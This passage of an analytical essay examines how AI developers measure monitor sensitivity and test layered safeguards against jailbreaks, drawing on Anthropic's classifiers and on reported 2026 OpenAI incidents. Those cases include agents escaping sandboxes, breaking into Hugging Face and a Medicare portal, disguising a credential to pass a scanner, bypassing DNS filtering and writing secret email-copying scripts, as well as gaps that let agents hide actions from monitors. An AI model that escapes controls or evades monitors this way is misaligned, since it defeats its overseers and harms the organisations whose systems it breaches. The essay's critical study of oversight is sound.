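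This problem affects some of Anthropic's claims more than others. In its deployment report, Anthropic says it would very likely notice if public universal jailbreaks were far more common than it expects. It can learn of them through its bug bounty and from vendors who search forums, and outsiders could search many of the same places. Anthropic also considers an attacker who finds a universal jailbreak and keeps it secret. It thinks this is unlikely to give anyone lasting help, because bounty hunters and others would probably soon find the jailbreak too. If they didn't, nothing would appear on the forums, and the offline monitor would be the main way to find out. Monitoring also matters more for the vetted customers whom Anthropic exempts from some of its classifiers, because fewer other layers apply to them.

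### Why a monitor tends to miss what the classifier missed

A monitor that serves as a backstop has to recognise the harmful requests that the classifier let through, and these may be much harder to recognise than the ones it blocked. Suppose people send 1,000 harmful requests and the classifier blocks 900 of them. The monitor recognises all of those 900, but only 50 of the other 100. The developer can correctly say that the monitor recognises 95% of harmful requests, but the monitor's sensitivity to breaches is only 50%.

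If the developer built the classifier and the monitor in similar ways, both are likely to have trouble with the same requests. Anthropic wrote descriptions of prohibited and permitted uses, had a model generate examples of each, and trained its real-time classifiers on those examples. A monitor trained from the same descriptions would tend to miss any danger they omit. Two systems built from the same underlying model may also misread the same technical jargon.

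An offline monitor can take more time than a small, fast classifier, which should help with requests the classifier couldn't analyse properly. The extra time helps less with kinds of request that neither system has learned to recognise. Only measurement can show how often a particular pair fails on the same requests.

The overlap can also grow over time. Anthropic uses some of the jailbreaks its monitor finds to improve its classifiers, as it should. Suppose there are 100 breaches a month, 60 of them of kinds the monitor recognises, and the developer retrains the classifier until it blocks all 60. Reports fall from 60 to zero, while breaches fall only from 100 to 40. The system is safer, but the monitor's sensitivity to the remaining breaches is now zero, although nobody has changed the monitor.

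### Checking only the positives

Doctors have a similar problem when they evaluate a screening test. Confirming whether a patient is ill may require an operation, and doctors are reluctant to operate on people who tested negative. Studies therefore tend to leave out the illnesses the test missed, which makes the test look more sensitive than it is. Statisticians call this verification bias. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a method of correcting for it in 1983.

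Suppose 1,000 people take a test and 100 test positive. Doctors examine all 100 and find that 80 are ill. They also examine 90 of the 900 people who tested negative and find that 4 are ill. The test detected 80 of the 84 people known to be ill, an apparent sensitivity of 95%. But the doctors examined only a tenth of those who tested negative, so the 4 ill people they found suggest about 40 among all 900. The test therefore detected about 80 of 120 ill people, or 67%. If the doctors had examined nobody who tested negative, the apparent sensitivity would have been 100%.

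The correction works only if, among people with the same test result, the doctors' choice of whom to examine was unrelated to who was actually ill, except through recorded factors such as age that the calculation can allow for. If the doctors picked the 90 people who looked sickest, multiplying by ten would exaggerate the number of missed illnesses.

A developer's staff introduce the same bias when they read only the conversations that a monitor has flagged, because they can remove false alarms but can't find what the monitor missed. Anthropic's review of its contractor platforms had this limit, so staff could not tell how many harmful conversations the model searching the transcripts had missed.

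### Planting cases and auditing the rest

The most direct way to measure a monitor's sensitivity is to plant harmful exchanges in the traffic and see how many it flags. Airports do something similar by inserting images of weapons into the X-rays that screeners watch.

Anthropic said it would run its monitors on traffic from its bug bounty, where it knows people are trying to get past the classifiers. This is a good test because the successful attempts have already got past the real-time layer. The public version of the report gives no figure for how many of these attempts the monitors catch.

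Planted cases can only represent attacks that somebody has thought of, so they can overstate a monitor's sensitivity. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of planted cases and of real breaches that resemble them, but only 10% of breaches that use unfamiliar techniques. If half of all real breaches use such techniques, the monitor's overall sensitivity is 50%, and 60 reports imply about 120 breaches rather than the 67 or so estimated from planted cases. Bounty hunters, unlike criminals, also have no reason to hide from the monitor, because they intend to report what they find.

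A random audit can turn up breaches that nobody had thought of. Staff read a random sample of the conversations that the monitor did not flag and scale up what they find, as in the screening example. But breaches are rare. If there are 100 missed breaches among 10 million unflagged conversations, a random sample of 3,000 has only a 3% chance of including one. For a 95% chance, staff would have to read about 300,000. Finding nothing in 3,000 conversations shows only that the rate is probably below one in 1,000, which could still mean nearly 10,000 breaches among the 10 million.

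A developer can use its readers more efficiently by sampling suspicious conversations more heavily. It might read one in ten of those that the monitor almost flagged and one in 10,000 of the others, then count each breach in the first group as ten and each breach in the second as 10,000. This works well if the monitor almost flagged most of the breaches it missed. If the monitor can't recognise some kind of breach, it will have rated those breaches harmless, and the estimate will depend on whether one of them happens to be sampled from the second group.

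The readers also have to recognise a breach. Anthropic considers that someone might get help with a weapon by asking only about seemingly benign topics, though it believes its classifiers make this unlikely. An auditor who read one of those conversations might see nothing wrong with it. If a developer uses language models as auditors because 300,000 conversations are too many for people to read, the audit may miss the same breaches as the monitor. Auditors also can't check conversations that the company hasn't kept, and Anthropic notes that its monitoring is limited by privacy and data retention rules.

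### Outside reports and a second detector

Bounty hunters, journalists and victims can all report breaches independently of the monitor. Their reports don't reveal the total number of breaches, since nobody knows what share outsiders hear about. But the developer can check each report against the monitor's records. If outsiders report 20 breaches and the monitor had already flagged 8 of them, its sensitivity is perhaps 40%.

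The estimate is only as good as the sample of breaches that outsiders collect, and they mostly hear about conspicuous ones, such as those that somebody boasts about online or that damage a monitored system. If an attacker only wants information and gets it, there may be no victim to complain until much later.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) says in its summary that the company assesses its real-time classifiers through bug bounties and other red-teaming. These tests have the advantage of not depending on the offline monitor. But they measure how hard the classifiers are to beat, so the company still needs another way to find out how often people beat them in actual use.

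Biologists also compare two sources when they count animals by capture–recapture. They catch some fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. Later they catch more, and the share of marked fish in the second catch indicates what share of all the fish they had marked.

A developer can do the same with two detectors that examine the same traffic over the same period. Let n₁ and n₂ be the numbers of breaches they detect, m the number that both detect, and N the unknown total. If the first detector catches the same share of the second detector's breaches as it does of all breaches, then m / n₂ = n₁ / N, and so

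N = n₁ × n₂ / m

If one detector finds 60 breaches and the other finds 50, with 30 in common, the estimated total is 60 × 50 / 30 = 100. Together they found 80, so they missed about 20.

This assumes that the detectors work independently, which is often false. Suppose there are 200 breaches, and 100 of them use a technique that neither detector recognises. On the other 100, the detectors work independently and find 60 and 50, with 30 in common. The developer sees the same numbers as before and again estimates a total of 100, which is half the true figure. Whenever two detectors tend to catch the same cases, m is larger than it would be under independence and the estimate is too low. If they tend to catch different cases, the estimate is too high. For two similar detectors, it is safest to treat the estimate as a minimum.

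The developer can reduce the problem by choosing detectors that work differently. One might analyze conversation text while the other uses only account behaviour, such as when accounts were opened and which payment methods they use. The estimate is still unstable when there are few breaches. If the detectors find 6 and 5 breaches with 3 in common, the estimated total is 10, but with 2 in common it is 15.

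### How two incidents came to light

In the summer of 2026, two incidents came to light in which OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out computer tasks on their own) had got into other organisations' systems during internal training and testing. Neither incident involved a user trying to misuse a released model, but both show how a developer finds out that its controls have failed.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, discovered the first incident with its own detection system. It reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the attack, but that it didn't yet know which model the system used. OpenAI writes in its technical report on the incident that it contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

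On July 19 a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems. No evidence initially linked this activity to the attack, and it later proved not to have contributed. On July 20 OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after the attack and had found traces of OpenAI's systems in its own investigation. On July 21 OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

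Until July 20, then, the two companies did not know they were investigating the same incident. Anyone comparing their incident lists would have found no overlap. Missed matches like this make m too small and a capture–recapture estimate too high.

OpenAI had also received earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent communicating through an unauthorised channel and cases of forbidden internet access. On June 27 an alert led responders to one of the evaluations, but on-call staff advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On July 5, after another alert, OpenAI took the affected system offline, but resumed the tests two days later. The leaders of the response had not realised how significant the communication between agents was.

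The sensitivity in the formula therefore has to account for the software that raises alerts, the people who interpret them, and activity that nobody monitors. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had monitors that read its models' written reasoning but did not run them on these evaluations, a gap it has since taken steps to close. If monitors cover 80% of activity and raise an alert for 90% of the breaches there, and staff recognise half of those alerts as breaches, the overall sensitivity is 36%.

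In the same post, OpenAI says that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But it also says that it used hindsight from its review of the incident to make its monitor better at finding this sort of behaviour. If the current monitor includes those improvements, OpenAI tested it on a case it had already studied. A good result would then be weak evidence that the monitor will catch the next incident, which may look quite different.

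The second incident took longer to surface. Early on June 19, Australian time, an agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12. The team found it in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face attack prompted this review. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) confirms that the company's models accessed Australian government websites in June without authorisation.

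The Australian government hadn't noticed the breach when OpenAI emailed the agency that runs Medicare on September 10. Agency staff read the email the next day. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

In July, therefore, neither organisation would have included this breach in a count of incidents, because neither had found it. Comparing their records would not have helped. OpenAI discovered it through a new search of old activity, which it made only after a different victim had noticed a different attack.

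Even when a developer knows about a breach, it may not disclose it publicly. Nolan (2026) writes in Fortune that OpenAI failed to disclose an incident in which its agents took over a German wiki site, and confirmed it only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about it for weeks. An outsider estimating the true number of breaches has to allow for both the share that the developer detects and the share that it discloses.

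Anthropic has also had to search its own records. On October 6 it told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that a review of its transcripts had found no unauthorised interactions with Australian government systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). This is somewhat reassuring, but how reassuring depends on how likely the review was to find such an interaction. Anthropic could measure this by mixing invented transcripts of similar incidents into the material and reporting how many the review found.

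### When one monitor can do both jobs

A developer can use one monitor both to catch breaches and to count them, as long as nobody draws conclusions that its count can't support. A second monitor just for counting would be expensive and would also miss some breaches.

Using the monitor to find and fix jailbreaks is harmless, because a jailbreak is worth fixing whatever its share of the total. Using the count to refute a claim is also harmless if staff have confirmed the breaches. If a developer has promised no more than 20 breaches a year and its monitor finds 25, the promise has failed, since any breaches the monitor missed would only raise the total.

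The count can also show a trend if the monitor's sensitivity stays the same. A developer can keep sensitivity closer to constant by running one version of the monitor over both years' traffic, although attackers may have changed their methods between the two years. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI used its monitors to look back over a training run and found that severe forms of unauthorised communication between agents had become more common as the run went on. This is good evidence of a real increase if the monitors could interpret the agents' reasoning about as well at the end of the run as at the beginning.

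The dual use becomes harmful when a developer cites a low count as evidence that its stack is safe without an independent measure of the monitor's sensitivity. With such a measure, it can publish a corrected figure. For instance, if planted cases and audits suggest that the monitor catches 20% to 40% of breaches, 60 reports imply 150 to 300 breaches. The developer should also decide beforehand when to stop trusting the count. It could let outsiders choose the planted cases each quarter and commit to withdrawing any claim based on the count if the monitor catches fewer than eight in ten of them.

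## Adding a layer after every failure

When a developer learns of a breach, it usually fixes the flaw, and the fix is often another layer. This is usually the right thing to do. But it can also keep a layered-safety claim going however many breaches there are:

1. The developer claims that stack 1 is safe, and somebody breaches it.
2. The developer adds a layer that would have stopped this breach, and claims that stack 2 is safe.
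3. Somebody breaches stack 2, the developer adds another layer, and so on.

If the developer states each claim in full, each breach of a stack counts against the claim about that stack. But no breach counts against the general claim that defence in depth will protect us, because that claim requires only that some stack be good enough. Popper argued that nobody can falsify a bare claim that something exists. We would have to try every possible stack to refute "some stack is safe", just as we would have to search everywhere to refute "somewhere there is a white raven".

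A run of failures should still lower our confidence in the next claim. If four claims in a row have failed and we know nothing else, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that the fifth will fail at (4 + 1) / (4 + 2), or 83%. The developer will reply that we do know something else, because it built stack 5 using what it learned from the first four. That may be true, and we can check.

### Why patching deserves respect

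Aviation became very safe partly because investigators study each crash and the industry changes its aircraft and procedures in response. With the Comet, the first jet airliner, this process failed before it worked. In January 1954, a Comet broke up over the Mediterranean. The airline grounded its Comets, engineers made dozens of modifications to address causes they thought possible, and flights resumed in March. Sixteen days later, another Comet broke up. This time investigators put a whole fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure until the metal cracked from fatigue. The same weakness threatened aircraft that had never crashed, and designers could now test for it.

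Software also improves through attacks. Böhme gives the example of the iPhone. For several years, people removed Apple's restrictions within a few weeks of each new model's release. In 2022 two researchers described a successful attempt that took eight more months of work after reaching a level of access that had once been enough.

Böhme argues that security claims should develop through counterexamples, as Lakatos thought mathematical theorems do. Lakatos's main example was Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, which relates the numbers of corners (V), edges (E) and faces (F):

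V − E + F = 2

A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, so the formula holds, since 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. A mathematician could save the formula by declaring that hollow cubes don't count as solids, but would learn nothing. It is better to find the step in the proof that fails. In one proof, we remove a face and stretch the remaining surface flat, which is impossible with the hollow cube. If we restrict the theorem to solids for which this step works, we also exclude a counterexample we hadn't considered, a square picture frame, which gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0.

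Similarly, Böhme wants engineers to work out why a protection failed, then change it to handle "the most general version" of the counterexample. He compares protections to a fishing net and holds that some fish will slip through any net. So his argument supports the developer's decision to fix stack 1, but not its announcement that stack 2 is safe. If the developer has evidence, it can say that stack 2 is better.

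### Learning from a breach or merely absorbing it

A fix may cover a class of failures or only one instance, and this is the first thing to check. After a jailbreak, a developer could block the exact prompt, any prompt that uses the same technique, or any answer with the same dangerous content. Blocking the exact prompt will probably stop almost nothing new, but Herley's ratchet suggests that the block will stay in the stack anyway.

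We should also ask which cases the developer tried the fix on. Engineers normally keep working on a fix until it stops the breach that prompted it, so passing that test tells us very little. A developer with 20 known jailbreaks could design its fix using 12 of them and keep the other 8 aside. If the fix stops all 12 but only 2 of the 8, it has mostly learned to recognise examples. New testers who invent their own attacks would provide a harder test. (Rerunning the old attacks is still worthwhile, since it would be embarrassing to fail those.)

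Finally, each new breach should take more effort than the last. Suppose two developers each hire expert testers, fix whatever flaw they find, and ask them to start again. The first developer's testers need 10, 12, 9 and 11 hours for successive breaches. The second's need 10, 40 and 160. Both can truthfully say they have fixed every known flaw, but only the second has evidence that its stack is getting harder to breach.

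Engineers use reliability-growth models to analyse series like these. In the 1960s James Duane, an engineer at General Electric, found that the total number of failures in machines under development often followed a simple curve:

N(t) = a × tᵇ

Here N is the number of failures after t hours of testing, and a and b are constants. If b is 1, failures keep coming at the same rate, and if b is below 1, they become rarer. The first developer had one breach after 10 hours and four after 42. A curve through these two points has b = ln 4 / ln 4.2, or about 0.97. The second had one after 10 hours and three after 210, so b is about 0.36.

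The model also forecasts the first developer's next breach after about 11 more hours and the second's after about 256. If breaches occur randomly at the rate the curve implies, the second developer has only a 5% chance of another breach within 10 hours. Because of the forecast, a fourth breach that soon would be a reason to doubt that the developer had learned as much as its series suggested.

A model also helps us judge whether the improvement was luck. Even if nothing had improved, three random waiting times would come out in rising order one time in six. But if testers found flaws at a constant average rate, each wait would be at least four times as long as the last only about 1% of the time. Three breaches are still very few, so the forecast could easily be wrong by a large factor.

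These calculations assume that the testers stay equally good. If they improve, the hours needed for a breach may stay flat or fall even though the fixes work, and Anthropic's automated attackers already do in a day or two what took bounty hunters weeks or months. A developer can correct for this by keeping a copy of stack 1 and having today's testers attack it too. If they need 11 hours to breach stack 4 but only 2 to breach stack 1, the fixes have made the stack harder to breach, even though the series is flat. The number of months between incidents is a poor substitute for hours of effort, because attackers may try much less in some months than in others.

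### Anthropic's rapid response

With rapid response, Anthropic tries to deal with classes of jailbreak by training a classifier on many variants of a known one. Peng, Michael and colleagues tested this approach in *Rapid Response* (2024). They gave several defences one example of each jailbreaking strategy, then attacked again. The best defence reduced the success rate more than 240-fold for attacks like the examples and more than 15-fold for less familiar ones.

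If half of all attacks had succeeded before, at most about 1 in 480 familiar attacks would still succeed, compared with up to 1 in 30 less familiar ones. The second result is still good, and it matters more for a claim about the future. But the less familiar attacks were new variants of strategies the defence had seen, so the experiment doesn't show how well the defence would work against a new strategy.

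Anthropic's later fix for Claude Fable 5 is harder to judge. Anthropic reported a success rate of over 99% for its new classifier, but that figure is for the technique that prompted the fix. Anthropic withdrew nothing after that breach, which was consistent with its earlier statement that it expected narrow jailbreaks.

Anthropic could get an effort series from its bug bounty by asking winners how long each universal jailbreak took and publishing the answers in chronological order, along with the version of the classifiers they attacked. Bounty hunters might exaggerate their hours, but that would be unlikely to explain a rise from 50 to 500.

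### OpenAI's long-running model

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which OpenAI published on July 20, 2026, describes one round of this cycle. The company had made limited internal use of a model built to work by itself for very long periods. The model often kept trying when it met a restriction, whereas earlier models tended to stop. It once spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment where it ran code, so that it could post results on GitHub, although it had been told to post them only on Slack. In another case it disguised a credential to get past a scanner.

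OpenAI paused access, wrote new evaluations based on the failures, and trained the model to retain its instructions for longer. It also added a monitor that tracks the whole session, because a series of steps can be unacceptable even if each step looks harmless by itself. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user. This was a well-chosen fix for a class of failures.

The test was weaker. OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed actions to be low in severity, but it gave no numbers. The model did not always do the same thing in a replay, but these were the situations for which OpenAI had designed the safeguards.

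OpenAI described some of the misses, so readers can disagree with its judgement of their severity. In one, the model issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill. The command timed out and did no harm, but the monitor might also miss a similar command that succeeds. An outside grader might have rated this miss as more severe, and OpenAI had not announced a standard of severity before the replay.

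OpenAI then restored limited access. It wrote on July 20 that it had "not observed any serious circumvention of safeguards" in the several weeks since. That same day, its investigators connected its own agents to the attack on Hugging Face. The attack did not strictly refute the claim, because the claim concerned the limited use of one model and the attack came from evaluations that OpenAI's monitors did not cover. OpenAI did not revisit the claim in its August posts about the incident and its new safeguards.

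The value of the claim also depends on how much agent activity OpenAI could monitor. For three weeks from July 21, an employee of METR and an employee of Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, tested OpenAI's internal monitoring of its agents as it stood on that date. They had access to the company's code and interviewed about a dozen of its staff (Rein and Kaufman, 2026, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*). According to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*, they estimated that the system could monitor only about 75% to 94% of the internal traffic of agents running on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model. They also found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of recent actions from being monitored. These figures are for OpenAI's internal agents in general, not the long-running model in particular. OpenAI says it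 has patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not checked.

### August's safeguards and September's escape

The Hugging Face incident included a much faster patch cycle. OpenAI's agents had been getting onto the internet through an internal service that supplied software packages. In early July the security team blocked a known route to higher privileges, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. OpenAI lists the rebuilt service and the agents' return to the internet under the same date, July 8. As in May, the agents got out by making the service send requests for them. The team had closed particular openings but left a more general weakness in place.

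The response in August was much broader. In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company announced a two-week pause in some training, stronger isolation for code that models write, and wider monitoring, which it said added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered. Together, it said, its security controls provided "defense in depth". It also made two claims that were specific enough to fail:

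- It had designed its network controls so that a single compromise of a workload or supporting service would not, by itself, give unauthorised access to the internet.
- For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

Fortune (2026) wrote that day that it was hard to tell whether the new protocols were adequate, because OpenAI had not yet published its technical report. A month later, Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune, in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, that the upgrades had been insufficient.

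On September 20, an agent in a training run was trying to identify the author of a blog post. It was supposed to have access only to a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the filtering of domain-name (DNS) look-ups, which computers use to find internet addresses, and reached a public chatbot. It sent a test question, got the right answer, and then sent 18 more, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

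The monitoring worked quite well at first. It detected the access after about 15 minutes, and a staff member began reviewing the alert within minutes. But the run did not stop automatically as it should have, which led to confusion about whether it was supposed to stop. Staff stopped it manually about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, they missed the deadline by about two hours, and outsiders can tell only because OpenAI had published the 30-minute limit.

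OpenAI's review then found earlier cases in which agents had reached outside services in a similar way. Its monitor had not given all of them the expected severity rating. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that an agent's failure to get the information it wanted had sometimes counted as a sign that its escape attempt had failed, even though requests had reached services outside the sandbox. As in the July judgement about the command that timed out, the agent's action looked less serious because it had not produced the result the agent wanted. OpenAI also found that a separate monitor for unusual DNS activity had excluded this training environment.

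OpenAI did not defend the first of its August claims on a technicality, though it could have. It could have argued that nobody had compromised a service, because the look-up system was only doing what its settings allowed, and that it had said in August that it was still putting its new requirements in place. Instead, it said that its safety case, the structured argument that the training was acceptably safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. It acknowledged that the incident had exposed a gap in its network controls. This comes close to withdrawing the claim, although OpenAI referred to the assumption in its safety case and not to the sentence it had published in August.

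OpenAI also paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and done more red-teaming. It decided not to resume training the model involved.

### Whether the September fix was different

OpenAI's first repair was to add blocking controls at two independent layers. OpenAI said either one would have prevented the access, but that is a claim about a past case. The company also restricted look-ups to a short list of permitted domains. This fix is more general because, unlike a list of forbidden domains, it blocks destinations that nobody has thought of.

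OpenAI then tested its defences on new cases. It moved training to offline environments and had its strongest models attack the barriers, as its *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes. The agents found previously unknown flaws, OpenAI fixed them, and training resumed on October 1, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). This was a much better test than July's replay because the attackers could find routes that the designers had not considered.

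Finding and fixing several flaws doesn't show how many remain. Knowing how much computing time the agents needed to find the first flaw, the second and the last would help estimate that. Automated attackers make these measurements fairly easy to collect, and a developer can run the same agents against the old barriers for comparison. The ten-week gap between the July and September incidents isn't a substitute for these measurements, because OpenAI had paused much of the relevant work for part of that time.

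OpenAI added another layer in November. Its Control Room can stop any research job within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and a monitoring model can give the order, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. If Control Room breaks down, frontier models stop producing output until it is working again. Control Room addresses a general problem that became clear in September, the lack of a reliable way to stop a run, and it would be useful whatever route the next agent takes. But the 35 seconds begin only after a person or a model decides to stop the job, and part of the trouble in September was uncertainty about that decision.

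A developer also has to say beforehand which events belong in its series. On November 18 OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but had never run them, as Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports. Someone testing the claim that OpenAI's agents stay within their instructions should count this event, but it would be unfair to count it as another escape onto the internet.

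### A verdict on the cycle

The general claim that enough layers will protect us fails on all four questions. It has no specific terms that a developer could fix in advance, and adding a layer creates no new result that would refute it. A developer can record every individual stack as refuted without ever recording the general claim as refuted. No decision depends on the claim, because developers respond to every breach by adding another layer.

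Anthropic's rapid response does better on the second question than on the others, because researchers tested the method on less familiar attacks and could have found that it didn't work. After the Fable 5 breach, though, Anthropic had no claim to withdraw.

OpenAI's July claim is the weakest of the specific claims because the company decided which misses were minor after seeing them and tested the monitor on situations it already knew about. But on the fourth question, OpenAI deserves credit for pausing access when the first failures appeared.

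OpenAI's conduct in August and September comes closest to a repair. Before the breach, it had published a time limit and a claim about its network. Afterwards, it admitted that an assumption was wrong and stopped work it would have preferred to continue. Outsiders could recognise some failures of the new controls, such as a job that runs for ten minutes after an order to stop. But OpenAI has not made its belief that the next set of controls will be enough open to refutation.

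A developer could make even that belief testable by forecasting how long future breaches will take. For example, it could predict that skilled testers will need at least 300 hours for the next breach and at least 600 for the one after. It could then commit to removing the dangerous capability from the model, instead of adding another layer, if both predictions fail.

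## The argument that more layers cannot hurt

A developer may see no need to check whether a new layer does harm. If a new filter blocks an attack that the other layers would have missed, the stack is safer, and if it blocks nothing, the stack is as safe as before. The developer concludes that adding a layer can never make a stack less safe, which is the monotonicity claim.

People find the claim convincing partly because a very similar argument is valid.

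### What the proof shows

Let B be the set of harmful requests that get through the existing stack, and M the set that the new layer would let through.

1. A request breaches the enlarged stack only if it gets past the old layers and the new one, so the new set of breaches is B ∩ M, the requests that belong to both sets.
2. Everything in B ∩ M is also in B, so the new layer has created no breaches and may have removed some.

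The argument works even for a filter that blocks requests at random. But it assumes that the new layer can only block, that attackers send the same requests as before, and that the old layers, including any human reviewers, treat those requests as they used to.

No observation can refute the proof, because it is mathematics. The monotonicity claim leaves out the proof's assumptions, so a single counterexample refutes it. A defender can exploit this difference. When someone asks for a test, the defender says that extra layers can't hurt. Suppose the test shows that reviewers became careless once they had a filter to rely on. The defender can then say that the filter worked perfectly and the reviewers are to blame, which may be true even though the stack is less safe than it was before.

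### Layers that do more than block

Safety equipment can cause accidents. At the Fermi nuclear reactor, an emergency safety device broke off and blocked coolant flow to the core, causing a near-meltdown, according to Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*. Wildavsky and Nichols, in *Nuclear Power Regulation*, warned that each new device in a nuclear plant interacts with the others and that safety systems may interfere with one another.

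The Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan has collected cases like this. During the Cold War, the US Air Force kept a B-52 bomber circling over its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland, so that if the station stopped reporting, the crew could check whether it had been destroyed. One of the bombers crashed about seven miles from the station. Arms Control Wonk's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2009), which retells the story from one of Sagan's books, points out that if the plane had hit the radar, the United States might have responded as if to a nuclear attack.

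Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, uses aircraft engines as a simpler example. An extra engine can keep a plane in the air if the others stop, but it can also catch fire and destroy the others. Sagan assumes that 40% of engine failures are catastrophic in this way. Suppose each engine has a 1% chance of failing on a flight (far too high for a real one) and any one engine can keep the plane up. Adding a second engine then lowers the chance of losing the plane from 1% to about 0.8%, but adding a third raises it to about 1.2%, which is worse than with one engine. Boeing used this sort of analysis when it gave the 777 two engines.

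Software layers can also introduce new dangers. Some antivirus programs and network appliances decrypt web traffic to look for threats. In 2017, Zakir Durumeric and colleagues examined popular versions of these products and found that nearly all of them made connections less secure. Similarly, an AI developer's monitor may keep copies of sensitive conversations, which somebody could steal, and an attacker can try to manipulate the classifier that reads their messages.

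A new layer can also change how the old ones behave. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) tested five AI guardrails, which are models that judge whether a request or an answer is safe. Adding even one harmless, irrelevant document to a guardrail's input reversed some of its judgments. The experiment used documents retrieved by a search system, but a new layer that adds notes or warnings to a conversation might similarly affect the layers that read it afterwards.

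### Attackers who change what they send

When a filter blocks a message immediately, an attacker learns that the attempt failed and can revise it. Suppose a new filter halves an attempt's chance of success from 2% to 1%, but its quick feedback leads the attacker to make 30 attempts instead of 10. If the attempts are independent, the attacker's overall chance of success rises from 18% to 26%. The filter works as designed, blocking half the requests that would otherwise have succeeded, but the stack is less safe against this attacker.

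Whether attackers respond like this depends on the filter and on the developer's other measures, such as closing accounts after repeated blocks. We can't learn this from the proof, because it assumes that attackers don't respond.

### Relying on the new layer

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan warned that the extra guards might make the sites less secure. One reason was that each new guard might be working with the terrorists. Sagan called this kind of fault, which can defeat all the safeguards together, a common-mode error. Another reason was what he called social shirking, in which people do less because they believe others will do the job.

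For example, two American fighter pilots shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994. The pilots were supposed to identify the helicopters independently, but the second pilot couldn't get a clear view and reported only that he saw two helicopters. Carroll (2004) explains in *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle* that each pilot assumed the other had identified the helicopters correctly.

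A reviewer who reads an AI model's answers could make the same mistake about a filter. Suppose the reviewer works alone at first and misses 5% of the harmful answers. The developer then installs a filter that misses 30% of them. The reviewer now assumes that most of the dangerous material is gone, reads less carefully, and misses 20% of the harmful answers that get past the filter. The joint miss rate is

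0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06

so it has risen from 5% to 6%. This happens even though the errors of the filter and the reviewer are independent.

If the reviewer relaxes after the filter is added, the stack improves only if the reviewer's new miss rate stays below r / f, where r is the share the reviewer originally missed and f is the share the filter misses. Here that limit is 0.05 / 0.30, or about 17%. If the filter missed only 5%, the reviewer could stop reading and the stack would be no worse than before. The greatest danger therefore comes from a weak filter that people trust as if it were strong.

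Sagan cites research that measured this sort of harm, finding that laws requiring safety caps on aspirin bottles led to more child poisonings because parents left the bottles outside the medicine cabinet. Other researchers have credited the caps with saving lives, so the overall effect is disputed. To find out whether the caps helped, researchers had to count poisonings in homes, because showing that a child can't open a cap isn't enough.

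### Time and money

Even if nobody relaxes, building and maintaining a new layer takes time that could be spent improving an existing one. Suppose a developer's classifier misses 10% of harmful requests. A team could spend three months cutting that to 4%, but it spends the time building a second filter instead, which misses 60% of the harmful requests that get past the classifier. The joint miss rate falls to 6%, so the developer can truthfully say that the new layer has made the stack safer, even though improving the classifier would have made it safer still.

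The result is worse if the team was needed to keep the classifier up to date. If the classifier's miss rate rises to 20% while the team works on the filter, the joint miss rate becomes 12%, above the original 10%. Building the filter has broken the assumption that the old layers stay the same, even though the filter itself doesn't change the classifier.

*Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) says that more guards caused similar problems at some American nuclear plants. Interviews with guards and other evidence suggested that the push for more security after 2001 had led to longer shifts, hurried hiring and pressure on pay.

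### The cost of false alarms

Each new layer usually flags some harmless cases. If one layer flags 2% of them, and five such layers make their mistakes independently, the share that at least one layer flags is

1 − 0.98⁵ = 0.096

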